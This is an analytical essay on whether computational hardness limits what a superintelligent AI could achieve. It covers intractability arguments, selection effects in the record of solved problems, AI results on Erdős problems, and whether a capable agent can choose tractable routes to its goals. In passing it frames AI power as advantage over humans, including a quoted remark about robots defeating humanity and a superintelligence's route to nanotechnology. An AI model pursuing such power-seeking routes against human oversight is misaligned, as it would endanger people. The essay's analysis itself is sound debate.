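# Whether goal-pursuing agents escape selection effects by choosing tractable routes

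## Hard problems, easy instances and the dispute over AI power

Computational complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the problem's size. For many practical tasks, such as scheduling and packing, nobody has found a method that is fast in every case, and most specialists believe none exists. Some writers conclude from this that there are limits on what any intelligence can achieve, and that a machine much cleverer than people would therefore gain far less power from its cleverness than many fear. Others reply that the cases people care about are mostly easy. The debate has since moved on to where those easy cases come from and whether a capable agent could count on meeting more of them.

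### Problems, instances and growth

In complexity theory, a *problem* is a general task and an *instance* is one case of it. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest tour that visits every city on any given list and returns to its start. A particular list of fifty cities is one instance. Complexity results apply to the problem as a whole and describe how the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the size of the instance, n. Growth is polynomial when the number of steps rises no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, and exponential when each extra item multiplies the number of steps, as in 2ⁿ.

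The difference between polynomial and exponential running times is easy to underestimate. On a computer that performs a billion steps a second, a method that takes n³ steps handles 50 items in about an eighth of a millisecond, while a method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs thirteen days. For 100 items, the cubic method takes a millisecond and the exponential one about 40 trillion years. In the same time, a computer a thousand times faster could handle instances ten times as large with the cubic method, but only ten more items with the exponential one. Most of the pessimism in this debate about what superintelligence could do starts from that last figure and treats greater intelligence like greater speed.

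Computer scientists call a method "efficient" if, roughly, it runs in polynomial time. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that an efficient method can solve, and NP contains those for which an efficient method can check a proposed solution. A problem is *NP-hard* if an efficient method for it would yield efficient methods for everything in NP. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard. So is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions that each involve at most three variables. Nearly everyone in the field expects that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it, so it remains a conjecture that no efficient method exists for these problems.

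The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, holds that the time any algorithm needs to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi put it forward in 1999. OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that one of its models had refuted it, and Anthropic published its own refutation hours later, according to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026). No outside expert had confirmed either proof when the reports appeared. Even if the proofs are correct, they don't settle whether P equals NP, because the algorithm OpenAI claims is subexponential but still slower than polynomial, as Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* explains. Anthropic's paper also disclaims any consequence for solving formulas in practice. A correct refutation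 may therefore not make any software faster, because theory of this kind is only loosely connected to practice.

NP-hardness limits AI power only loosely, partly because it is a claim about the worst case. If P and NP differ, no efficient method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem. A single instance therefore can't be NP-hard. For any fixed list of fifty cities, some trivial program prints the shortest tour, and the difficulty lies in finding one efficient method that works for all lists.

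*Average-case* difficulty, unlike worst-case difficulty, depends on which instances turn up and how often. Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the example of the sorting method Quicksort, which has a worse worst case than merge sort but which programmers often prefer because it is usually faster. The travelling salesman problem shows the same gap. Specialists have found provably shortest tours for instances of up to 85,900 cities, where listing the possible tours would be hopeless. *Approximate* answers are possible for even larger instances. By 2007 there was a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world whose length was within 0.0474% of the optimum.

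No known algorithm efficiently solves every instance of 3-SAT or related NP-complete problems, yet modern solvers handle some instances with millions of variables. *Towards Solving NP-Complete and Other Hard Problems Efficiently in Practice* (2026) argues from this discrepancy that researchers should study the instances that actually arise instead of the general case. That seems sensible, but the terms "average" and "actually arise" both presuppose some population of instances, and the later dispute depends on what that population is.

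### The intractability argument

The *intractability argument* is the claim that hard problems keep any intelligence from gaining great power, so more intelligence helps little. The science-fiction writer Ramez Naam gave an early version in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, which began as a guest post on the novelist Charlie Stross's blog and has drawn many replies. It was in circulation by February 2014, when Hertling (2014) published a friendly rebuttal, *the singularity is still closer than it appears*.

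Naam argues against the "hard takeoff", in which an AI repeatedly redesigns itself and becomes godlike almost at once. He thinks this is almost certainly wrong because most real-world problems do not scale linearly. His main example is computational chemistry, which is still hard even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computing than it did in the 1950s. Solving the exact equations is infeasible for more than a few electrons, and even the fastest and least accurate approximate methods take time proportional to N².

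He then carries the square over to the design of minds. If designing intelligence is an N² problem, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could make a successor 40% more intelligent than itself. That successor could manage only a further 19%, and the whole series would top out at a doubling. The figures fit a simple rule in which each generation's improvement factor is the square root of the previous one. Starting from 2, the factors are 2^(1/2) ≈ 1.41, then 2^(1/4) ≈ 1.19, and so on. The exponents ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … add up to 1, so all the factors multiplied together approach 2. (In the original post Naam had the AI designing a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern objected that it could simply copy itself and get 100%, and the revised figures avoid that objection.)

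N² is polynomial, and complexity theory counts quadratic problems as easy, so NP-hardness plays no part in this result. The ceiling comes from assuming that the effort available for the next design grows only with the designer's intelligence, while computing power and time stay fixed. Naam discusses exponential difficulty in a follow-up post, which Gwern quotes. He names the travelling salesman problem ("at least to find an exact solution"), the modelling of quantum systems and some cases of protein folding, and suggests that boosting intelligence might well belong with them. He also concedes that his growth curves leave out new hardware. Naam therefore makes two arguments, one about diminishing returns and one about intractability, and only the second draws on the theory described above.

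Gwern filled in the gaps and set out the intractability argument as a chain of eight steps. In paraphrase:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve belong to hard complexity classes, such as the NP-hard problems.
2. Agents can solve tasks of that kind only when the instances are small.
3. The best agent will therefore solve instances only slightly larger than other agents can.
4. A slightly larger instance brings only a slightly larger reward.
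5. Slightly larger rewards have small consequences in the long run.
6. An AI that became the best agent would thus have only small long-term consequences.
7. If each AI has small consequences, all AIs together have small consequences.
8. So the arrival of intelligent machines will change little.

Gwern grants that the conclusion follows from the premises but rejects the first five as questionable or false. Complexity theory bears only on steps 1 to 3. He answers step 1 by pointing to average cases, approximations and the freedom to change the problem. He answers step 3 by noting that the theory omits constant factors by design, and that a powerful agent can acquire more computers. This second reply is weaker than it looks where growth is exponential, because a millionfold increase in computing lets a method that takes 2ⁿ steps handle only about twenty more items. It works well where growth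 is slower. Steps 4 and 5 concern the value of a small advantage, and Gwern replies that small advantages compound.

The reconstruction's conclusion is also stronger than Naam's. He was arguing against a sudden runaway, and he says that digital minds with human-level reasoning would be "a big deal". Someone could accept all of Gwern's objections to step 8 and still doubt that an AI will become godlike within days.

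In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) offers a more careful version of the argument. He concedes that much of complexity theory is about the worst case, and that much of AI consists of heuristics, rules of thumb that do well in practice on problems that are intractable in the worst case. But he argues that the quality of heuristics has fundamental limits too, and that some classes of problem will defeat even a superhuman intelligence that is content with approximate answers.

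Walsh is right about the mathematics if P and NP differ. When the "distances" in a travelling salesman instance may be any numbers, no efficient method can guarantee a tour within even a hundred times the shortest. When the cities are points on a flat map, efficient methods can guarantee a tour as close to the shortest as one likes, though closer guarantees take more time. So the limits on approximation also depend on the kind of instance. Walsh shows that there are problems no agent can solve well, but he does not show that any of them would stop an AI from doing something it wanted to do. Yampolskiy (2017) makes roughly this point in *The Singularity May Be Near*, arguing that superintelligence doesn't require solving the unsolvable and that there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty.

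More recent sceptics try to close that gap. Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, a 2025 essay on an investment firm's blog, asserts that intractable natural problems surround humanity and that AIs will probably be limited by them just as people are. It gives the travelling salesman problem and two similar problems as examples, but offers no evidence about how hard their everyday instances are.

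### From easy instances to chosen ones

The usual answer is that most real instances are easy. Logistics firms plan deliveries and chip designers verify circuits even though these problems are NP-hard, so we should expect an AI to manage too.

The reply is that solved instances are not a fair sample. People mostly work on problems they have some hope of solving, and abandon or never begin the others, so the record makes problems look easier than they are. This is a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises when something related to the question has filtered the cases we observe. A visitor who judged the difficulty of mountains by the ones with paths to the top would make the same mistake. If the reply is right, we can infer little from the successes of SAT solvers about the problems an agent with unusual ambitions would face.

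One reply to this argument, the *route-choice reply*, is that a capable agent also chooses its problems. It has no more reason than a human researcher to work on an intractable problem when an easier one would serve its purpose. Its problems will therefore be selected in the same way as those in our record, so the easy instances we observe are a fair sample of those it will face. The question from here on is whether this reply holds, and for which goals.

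A *route* is one way of reaching a goal, made up of subproblems that the agent must all solve. Suppose a company wants to spend less on deliveries. One route is to compute better tours for its vans. Another is to open a second warehouse closer to its customers, which means finding a site, raising the money and hiring staff, and this route fails if any one of those parts does. A subproblem is *tractable* if the agent can solve it with the time, computing power and knowledge it has, and a route is tractable if all its subproblems are. This usage is looser than the complexity theorist's. An exponential search over twelve cities is tractable on a laptop, while a polynomial method that takes n³⁰ steps is impractical for all but the smallest inputs. Tractability here also depends on the agent, so a route may be tractable for a machine but not for a person.

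### Three meanings of power

The parties often disagree about what power would amount to, and a good deal of the dispute comes from this.

Sometimes power means omnipotence, the ability to solve any problem. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues against fears of an "all-powerful superintelligence", partly on the ground that more computing helps most with well-structured tasks like chess and theorem proving. Pebblebed likewise insists that there are no gods even in the world of pure information. Complexity theory easily refutes claims of omnipotence, but it is hard to find anyone who makes them. Gwern concludes that complexity shows at most that neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) also state that superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent.

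Power can also mean an absolute level of achievement, such as curing ageing or building a swarm of solar collectors around the sun. Naam's ceiling at a doubling of intelligence and Walsh's doubt about runaway growth are both claims about power in this sense. As a general measure, Genewein and colleagues draw on the Legg-Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. Hardness may matter a great deal to absolute achievement, but its effect depends on which subproblems lead to the particular achievement and how hard the relevant instances are.

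Finally, power can mean an advantage over humans. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, remarks that robots trying to defeat humanity would not need to solve arbitrary NP problems efficiently, only to have imperfect heuristics that are better than ours. Go, for example, is at least as hard as anything in NP when played on boards of arbitrary size, yet programs beat every human player without playing perfectly. Genewein and colleagues also define superintelligence in relative terms, as a system that, at a minimum, reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. If a barrier stops humans and machines at the same place, such a system still keeps its lead everywhere else. Walsh can therefore expect superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years and still deny the singularity.

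The strength of the route-choice reply depends on which meaning of power is at issue. It doesn't support claims of omnipotence, because an omnipotent agent would have to solve any problem it was given. It supports claims about an absolute achievement only if there is at least one tractable route to that achievement and the agent can find it. The test for an advantage over humans is harder to state, because people choose their problems too. A machine gains an advantage only where it can take routes that people can't, or take the same routes faster, and where people don't manage to stop it.

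## Why the problems we see solved look easy

To judge how strong the selection effect is, we need to separate the record, the population and the filter. The record is what we observe, which is the problems people solved and, with luck, the ones they tried. The population is the wider set of problems for which we want to infer a solver's success rate, such as everything an ambitious agent might need to do. The *filter* is whatever determines which problems in the population get into the record.

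### A thousand problems

Suppose there are 1,000 problems, 100 of them easy and 900 hard, and that solvers mostly try the easy ones.

| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in the population | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Attempted | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Solved | 76 | 1 | 77 |
| Success rate per attempt | 95% | 2.2% | 62% |
| Expected solutions if solvers tried everything | 95 | 20 | 115 |

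Someone who studies only the 77 solved problems will find that 76 were easy and may conclude that problems in general are easy. Someone who also sees the failures will calculate a success rate of 62% per attempt, which is still encouraging. But if the solvers attempted all 1,000 problems, with the same success rates on easy and hard ones, they would solve only about 115, or 11.5%.

Both percentages are weighted averages of the same two success rates, 95% on easy problems and 2.2% on hard ones. They differ because easy problems make up 64% of the attempts but only 10% of the population. The two averages would agree if solvers tried easy and hard problems in proportion to their numbers, or did equally well on both, but neither is likely in practice.

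The 11.5% is uncertain because it rests on one success in 45 attempts at hard problems. A standard 95% confidence interval for that success rate runs from under 0.1% to about 12%, so the overall figure could be anything from 10% to 20%. The 11.5% also assumes that the untried hard problems would be solved at the same rate as the 45 that were tried. Those 45 were probably the most promising of the 900, so the others would probably have a lower success rate.

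A selection effect doesn't show that the unseen problems are hard, though. If the population were reversed, with 900 easy problems and 100 hard ones, and the solvers made the same 125 attempts, the record would be the same. But if they tried every problem, they would now solve about 86% of them. We can't tell from the record alone which of these populations we are in. So the selection effect weakens an argument for optimism about what AI could do, but a sceptic would still have to support pessimism separately.

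### Choosing, reporting and encoding

The simplest filter is that people choose which problems to solve. *NP-hard problems aren't always hard*, an essay on cryptography and AI, suggests that people are good at avoiding formally hard problems. They look for easy problems, skip dead ends and sometimes answer a different question from the one they started with. The essay's example of something machines couldn't do was composing a symphony. Composers don't have to write a great symphony to whatever specification a stranger gives them. They can drop a theme that leads nowhere, so the audience hears only the themes that worked.

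In mathematics, much of this choosing happens before a problem has a clear statement. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work, discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them. A count of proved lemmas leaves out that earlier stage, including all the statements that people considered and gave up on.

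Selective reporting adds another filter. In his lecture to the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao said of AI results that "successes are announced and failures are not." Adamczewski and Bloom call the announced solutions a numerator without a denominator. In the example above, if the 48 failures go unreported, the visible success rate rises from 62% to 100%.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August 2026, is an example. It presents "a selection of ten results" on long-standing open problems. OpenAI put the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000, in a statement quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. That figure covers only the ten successes, so estimating what such results cost in general would also require the cost of the problems that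 the model tried and failed to solve.

Surveys that collect such claims have the same gap. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) tabulates open problems that mathematicians and AI systems claim to have settled, and warns against reading the table as a definitive count. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counted 57 entries under the heading of AI working largely alone in a community wiki of AI work on one large collection of problems. But the wiki doesn't record how many problems people tried, and it mixes full solutions with partial, incorrect and unverified ones.

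The third filter is less obvious because it acts on how people write a problem down. In a 2024 post, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described a puzzle about the success of solvers for SAT, the general form of 3-SAT. Optimisation and machine learning now handle so many of the NP problems that come up in practice that we seem to live in a computational utopia, which he calls Optiland. Yet cryptography, which needs problems that are hard on average, still works.

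This looks contradictory in terms of the five worlds that Impagliazzo said in 1995 we might live in. We can't be in both Heuristica, where P and NP differ but NP-complete problems are easy on average, and Cryptomania, where public-key cryptography is possible. Fortnow answers that solving the problems that arise in practice is different from solving problems that are easy on average, and that theorists have no good definition of the first. He also passes on a suggestion from SAT solver researchers that the hard problems are the ones somebody designed to be hard.

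One of his readers describes how this could happen. It is easy to build small, easily recognised formulas that defeat every SAT solver. The people who write solvers ignore these formulas because they don't turn up in industrial use. Engineers who need to turn their own problems into formulas learn to avoid such patterns, which gives the solver-writers even less reason to care about them.

A textbook example is the formula stating that n + 1 pigeons can each have their own hole when there are only n holes. This is obviously false, but the standard solving method needs exponentially many steps to refute it when the formula lists the conditions pigeon by pigeon. An engineer who runs into that pattern can restate the problem with a counting rule or use a different tool. After a few decades of such changes, the formulas in circulation suit the solvers, and a collection of "real-world instances"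 will be easier to solve than the engineers' original tasks would have been in a random encoding.

Another reader says that solvers often fail, but that researchers rarely publish a failure unless they can connect it to a general phenomenon, and it is hard to work out why a solver failed. These accounts are informed but anecdotal, and a third reader, who teaches a course on the subject, says that no one really knows why SAT solvers do so well. Still, the encoding filter is only partly a distortion. The engineer who restates the pigeon problem has solved the underlying task, and an AI could learn to restate problems too, but we can't learn from the solver's record how often a helpful restatement exists.

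Cryptography is a useful check because cryptographers choose problems for their difficulty. They need problems that are hard in almost every instance, and as *NP-hard problems aren't always hard* explains, NP-hardness doesn't guarantee that. Most randomly generated SAT formulas, for example, are easy. Cryptographers rely instead on tasks such as factoring the product of two large primes, where nearly all suitably chosen instances seem hard. Our civilisation has therefore collected both problems that look easy and problems that look very hard, in each case by choosing them for that quality.

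### Proteins that fold

Natural selection can filter problems without anybody choosing them. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. In standard simplified models, finding the lowest-energy shape of an arbitrary chain is NP-hard, yet most proteins in living cells fold quickly and reliably.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, once concluded from cases like this that nothing that has physically happened on Earth can have been NP-hard. His examples were proteins folding, new enzymes evolving and human ancestors' brains solving problems. He thought anything NP-hard would require unknown and exotic physics to happen.

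Taken literally, the claim fails because a single event, like a single instance of a problem, can't be NP-hard. One critic also objected that small instances can be easy, since he could solve a travelling salesman problem with four stops in his head, and Yudkowsky conceded the point. Another observed that some instances are neither trivial nor impossible but take months or centuries, which natural processes have had.

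There is a more sensible claim underneath. As far as anyone knows, physical processes don't quickly solve large worst-case instances of NP-hard problems. So if a cell folds its proteins in moments, what the cell does can't amount to solving such instances, and NP-hardness gives no reason to expect that a computer couldn't learn to predict the result. (Most theorists do believe that simulating quantum mechanics on an ordinary computer takes exponential time in general, so a process that is quick in nature may still be slow to simulate.)

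Aaronson had earlier answered a bolder argument of this kind, about soap bubbles. When someone dips two plates joined by pegs into soapy water, the film that forms between the pegs tends to settle into a short network connecting them. Finding the shortest such network is NP-hard, and two academics had argued that since soap films find it fast, P must equal NP. Aaronson replied that a film may reach the shortest network when there are only a few pegs, but there is no reason it should in general, just as a rock stays in a mountain crevice even if it could reach a lower position by rolling up first and then down.

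Natural selection makes the evidence from proteins weaker still. An organism whose essential proteins tangled or stuck halfway would tend to leave fewer descendants, so the sequences that exist today are mostly ones that fold. They form a tiny and highly structured part of all possible sequences, which a critic of Yudkowsky describes as a "tractable island inside an intractable ocean". Their reliable folding is evidence only about those sequences. The claim that folding is easy "for all proteins relevant to life" is nearly true by construction, because a chain that doesn't fold is unlikely to become relevant to life.

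In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many natural proteins almost as accurately as laboratory measurement. It had learned from many known structures and from families of related natural sequences. Its success shows that among the proteins that evolution kept, the relation between sequence and shape is regular enough for a machine to learn. It does not show that anyone can efficiently find the lowest-energy shape of an arbitrary amino-acid chain, so it does not contradict the NP-hardness results.

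However, the critic goes too far in the other direction by saying that a solver specialised to evolved proteins is guaranteed to fail on all others. Worst-case hardness guarantees only that any efficient method will fail on some chains. How well a method does on chains that never evolved has to be tested, and attempts to design new proteins provide direct evidence.

Yudkowsky used the fact that natural proteins fold to argue that AI's success at predicting their shapes was foreseeable. Natural proteins are a selected set, but they were the set he wanted to make predictions about, so the selection didn't bias his argument. Selection does introduce a bias when somebody cites AlphaFold as evidence about problems that no process has sorted beforehand.

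### Open problems in mathematics

We can roughly estimate these selection effects from recent work on AI and mathematics, because some researchers have run AI systems through lists of problems fixed in advance, while others have published the results they thought best. Many of the lists draw on the hundreds of conjectures that Paul Erdős posed in the 20th century. The mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues them on a website, which by September 2026 held 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved.

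A problem listed as open may already have been solved. According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), the "open" label on the Erdős Problems site roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice-president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of these problems, but it had found existing solutions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.

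Over one week in December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini model, on all 700 Erdős problems that the site then marked as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that Aletheia's own checking procedure passed 212 answers as possibly correct. Human mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of these and found that 137 were fundamentally flawed. The other 63 were technically correct, but 50 of those answered a reading of the problem that Erdős hadn't intended, often a trivial one.

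That left 13. Nine of these already had a solution in the literature, which Aletheia had either located or rediscovered. The other four answers seemed new, but two of them settled only part of a problem.

The same week of work thus yields several accurate percentages, and a press release and a sceptic could cite different ones. Aletheia was technically right in 31.5% of the graded answers and meaningfully right in 6.5%. It gave a meaningful answer to 1.9% of the 700 problems and a new one to 0.6%.

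Even the 0.6% figure may be too high or too low. The number of apparently new solutions fell from nine as experts searched the literature, and it may fall again. But no human graded the 488 answers that the checking procedure set aside, and the first human pass favoured speed over accuracy, so some correct solutions may have been missed. Feng and colleagues attribute the "open" status of the solved problems to obscurity rather than difficulty, and say that the right expert could easily have solved any of them, with one possible exception.

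Adamczewski and Bloom describe another sweep, in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching agent on 353 statements derived from Erdős problems and resolved nine. The nine came from seven problems, only four of which the agent unambiguously resolved. The list consisted of statements that volunteers had already translated into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, so the encoding filter had already been applied before the agent started.

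Bloom then helped build a list that left out the easy problems. He chose 68 conjectures from the 652 unsolved problems because they were interesting and seemed difficult, and he required that a human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, reports how five AI models did on these conjectures. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with up to $300 and 72 hours to produce a proof or disproof in Lean. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, and the other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none.

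With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures. This cost over $220,000 in total, compared with roughly $20,000 for the original benchmark run. Another 172 attempts on most of the remaining conjectures produced nothing. Astra had already solved one of the five, Erdős's first serious problem, during the original run, but that solution didn't count because it cost $405.

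This list has the opposite selection effect, because Bloom favoured problems that looked hard and any problem that an AI had already solved by August 2026 was ineligible. The 3% success rate on the remaining problems therefore probably understates the rate for open Erdős problems in general. The Lean requirement lowers the rate further. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, the ordinary proof was 18 pages long, and a later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines of code.

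First Proof, by contrast, is a benchmark whose problems come from mathematicians' current research. For each problem in the batch released on 14 October 2026, the contributors already had a complete, unpublished proof of at most twelve pages. *From Solvers to Research* reports that Astra passed seven of the ten problems, with one model call per problem and a total cost of $36. The best system, ProofCouncil, passed nine.

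Astra solved seven in ten of these problems for less than $4 each, and two in 68 of Bloom's for up to $300 each. Some of the gap comes from the marking, since First Proof accepts ordinary prose and allows small errors that are easy to correct. But most of it probably comes from the choice of problems. Every First Proof problem was known to be tractable, because a person had solved it in a few pages before any machine was given it. This is a smaller case of the 1,000-problem example, with a model whose abilities changed little between the two tests.

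OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 is harder to interpret. It contains 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems in an internal evaluation, which OpenAI says it had expanded after the model's scores reached the ceiling of its existing mathematics benchmarks. OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

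*From Solvers to Research* warns that neither dividing 722 by 4,000 (18%) nor dividing the 372 families by 4,000 (9%) gives a success rate. One problem can produce several manuscripts, because a family may include alternative proofs and consequences of the main result. The model may also have solved problems that OpenAI thought too minor to include, which would make the true rate higher, and some of the published proofs may be wrong, which would make it lower.

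The checking is far from finished. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because they shared a sign error, leaving 719. It also revised fourteen others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) says that about 42% of the main results have a version in Lean. A Lean version can confirm that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement matches the original problem or that the result is new.

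OpenAI gave the number of problems attempted, which it hadn't usually done before, but withheld the model's name and the prompts. An independent advisory group had urged AI companies to disclose both, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results.

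The release did allow one outside check, because some of its targets were on a list someone else had fixed beforehand. All 68 of Bloom's conjectures were open in August. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of them, many in OpenAI's release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page.

| List | Who fixed it | Size | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
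| Erdős problems marked open, December 2025 (Aletheia) | Bloom's website | 700 | 4 new, 13 in all | 0.6%, 1.9% |
| Erdős statements available in Lean (proof-searching agent) | Volunteers who translated them | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| Hard Erdős conjectures, $300 each (Astra) | Bloom | 68 | 2 | 2.9% |
| The same conjectures, all of Epoch AI's attempts (Astra) | Bloom | 68 | 5 | 7.4% |
| The same conjectures, any solver, by 29 October 2026 | Bloom | 68 | 17 | 25% |
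| Research problems with short unpublished proofs (Astra) | The mathematicians who had solved them | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| OpenAI's internal evaluation (unreleased model) | OpenAI | about 4,000 | 719 manuscripts in 372 families | no valid rate |

The 25% isn't comparable with the rows above it, because it pools every solver and their total spending is unknown. It is still the result in the table that a pessimist would find hardest to explain. A specialist picked these conjectures because they looked hard, yet the best publicly tested model solved two of them on its first try, and a quarter had been solved within three months. "Hard" in this record meant hard for the people and machines that had tried so far. Someone who argued in August that the selection effect showed a lasting barrier would have been wrong about at least 17 of the 68 conjectures.

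Chosen successes are also good evidence for some conclusions. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls AI's headline results an existence proof that machines can make highly significant contributions to mathematical research. One correct solution to a famous problem is enough to establish that, however many other attempts failed. This is why Adamczewski and Bloom treat the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, on which mathematicians had written numerous papers, as a watershed. A chosen success can't establish how the same system would do on the next problem, and the table suggests that this depends heavily on who chooses the problems.

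## The reply that a capable agent can choose its route

The selection effect undermines inferences from solved problems to problems in general, but an agent only has to solve the problems that stand between it and its goals. If a capable agent chooses those problems in roughly the way people choose theirs, the record of solved problems might be quite a good guide to its prospects.

### The four premises

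Spelled out, the route-choice reply has four premises:

1. Agents pursuing goals picked the easy instances that we observe.
2. A more capable agent picks at least as well as they did.
3. There are several routes to its goals.
4. It can tell cheaply which of those routes are tractable.

The conclusion is that the instances we observe are a fair sample of those the agent will face.

The statistical idea behind this is sound, because whether a sample is fair depends on the population it is meant to represent. The visitor who judges mountains by the ones with paths will be wrong about mountains in general, but right about what to expect on next year's holiday if she plans to keep to paths again. A surveyor who has to climb every peak in the range shouldn't rely on her judgment.

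Suppose the problems fall into types. For each type, let q be its share of the pool, a the chance that a solver attempts a problem of that type, and s the chance that an attempt succeeds. The success rate over the whole pool is the sum of q × s across the types. The success rate per attempt is the sum of q × a × s divided by the sum of q × a. A new agent that draws on the same pool, with the same habits of choice and at least the same skill at each type, can expect at least the per-attempt rate. In the 1,000-problem example, that rate is 62%, and the whole-pool rate of 11.5% doesn't apply to the agent.

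This works only if the record includes failed attempts. The reply accounts for selection in which problems are attempted, but not in which attempts are reported, and an agent that chooses problems as mathematicians do will also run into the kinds of failure they never published. The agent must also be choosing from the same pool of problems. If only 10 of the 1,000 problems were easy, an agent with the same habits of choice would succeed in about 15% of attempts.

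Premise 1 is mostly true of the successes in mathematics and industry, but not of natural proteins, which nobody picked. Premise 2 may fail because more capable agents tend to take on more ambitious goals. A strong climber may fall more often than a weak one because she tries harder cliffs. Similarly, an agent that uses its extra ability to pursue more ambitious goals won't necessarily succeed more often than we do, even though it could always copy the choices of a less capable agent.

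The reply depends heavily on premise 3. Suppose that a route has five subproblems and that each has an even chance of being tractable, independently of the others. The whole route is then tractable with a probability of 1 in 32, or about 3%. With ten such routes, the chance that at least one is tractable is 27%, and with a hundred it is 96%. So an agent with many routes can be fairly sure that at least one is tractable, even if half of all subproblems are not. The calculation assumes that routes fail independently, so it overstates the chance when routes share a subproblem. Even if a tractable route exists, the agent still has to find it, which is why the reply needs premise 4.

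### Drexler's engineers

The earliest clear case of this argument seems to be about proteins. In *Molecular engineering*, the engineer Eric Drexler (1981) proposed that people design new proteins as a first step towards machines that build things to atomic specifications. The obvious objection was that chemists couldn't yet predict a natural protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, so they seemed a long way from designing a sequence that would take a shape they wanted.

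Drexler answered that scientists and engineers have different problems. Scientists want to predict the shapes of all natural proteins, and natural selection hasn't made that easier. A protein survives selection if its chain folds reliably and stays folded long enough to do its job. Random mutations are unlikely to make the fold more stable or the folding easier to predict, so natural proteins pick up disruptive changes until they are only just stable enough, at which point selection stops the decline.

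Engineers, on the other hand, need to understand only enough proteins "to produce useful systems in a reasonable number of attempts." There are 20 standard amino acids, so a chain of 1,000 can have about 10^1300 different sequences. Drexler supposed that one random sequence in 10^9 might fold predictably, or as few as one in 10^700. Even the lower rate would leave about 10^600 predictable sequences, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

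If the guessed fraction is right, these numbers imply that predictable sequences exist, but not that anyone can find one. If one sequence in a billion were predictable, blind trial would be enough, because laboratory selection experiments can search up to about 10^15 sequences, according to David Baker's 2019 essay *What has de novo protein design taught us about protein folding*. If only one in 10^700 were predictable, blind trial would be hopeless, since Baker estimates that even evolution has sampled far fewer than 10^20 proteins in the history of life.

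Drexler's argument therefore rests on his next claim, that engineers can place charged, water-repelling and cross-linking groups along the chain to favour one stable shape. In effect, he claims that engineers can find tractable cases easily, and in 1981 there was very little evidence for this. He could cite one artificial chain of 34 amino acids, designed to interact with RNA, that had proved active.

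He also had other routes in mind. If proteins proved too hard to design, he thought engineers could develop a different chain molecule that coiled more predictably. He argued that anyone who thought the whole programme infeasible would have to believe that protein design would stay infeasible indefinitely, that complex machines can't consist of proteins, or that protein machines can't build a second generation out of tougher materials. In this report's terms, these objections correspond to three subproblems on one route, and he expected each subproblem to have many solutions.

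Yudkowsky's version replaces the engineer with a superintelligence. In 2008 he thought predicting protein structure was the hardest or least likely step on a superintelligence's path to nanotechnology, so he claimed only that it could predict the structures of proteins it had chosen because their folding was especially predictable. People told him at the time that a superintelligence was very unlikely to solve the protein folding problem. AlphaFold, which is nothing like a superintelligence, later predicted the structures of the natural proteins he had left out of his claim as too difficult.

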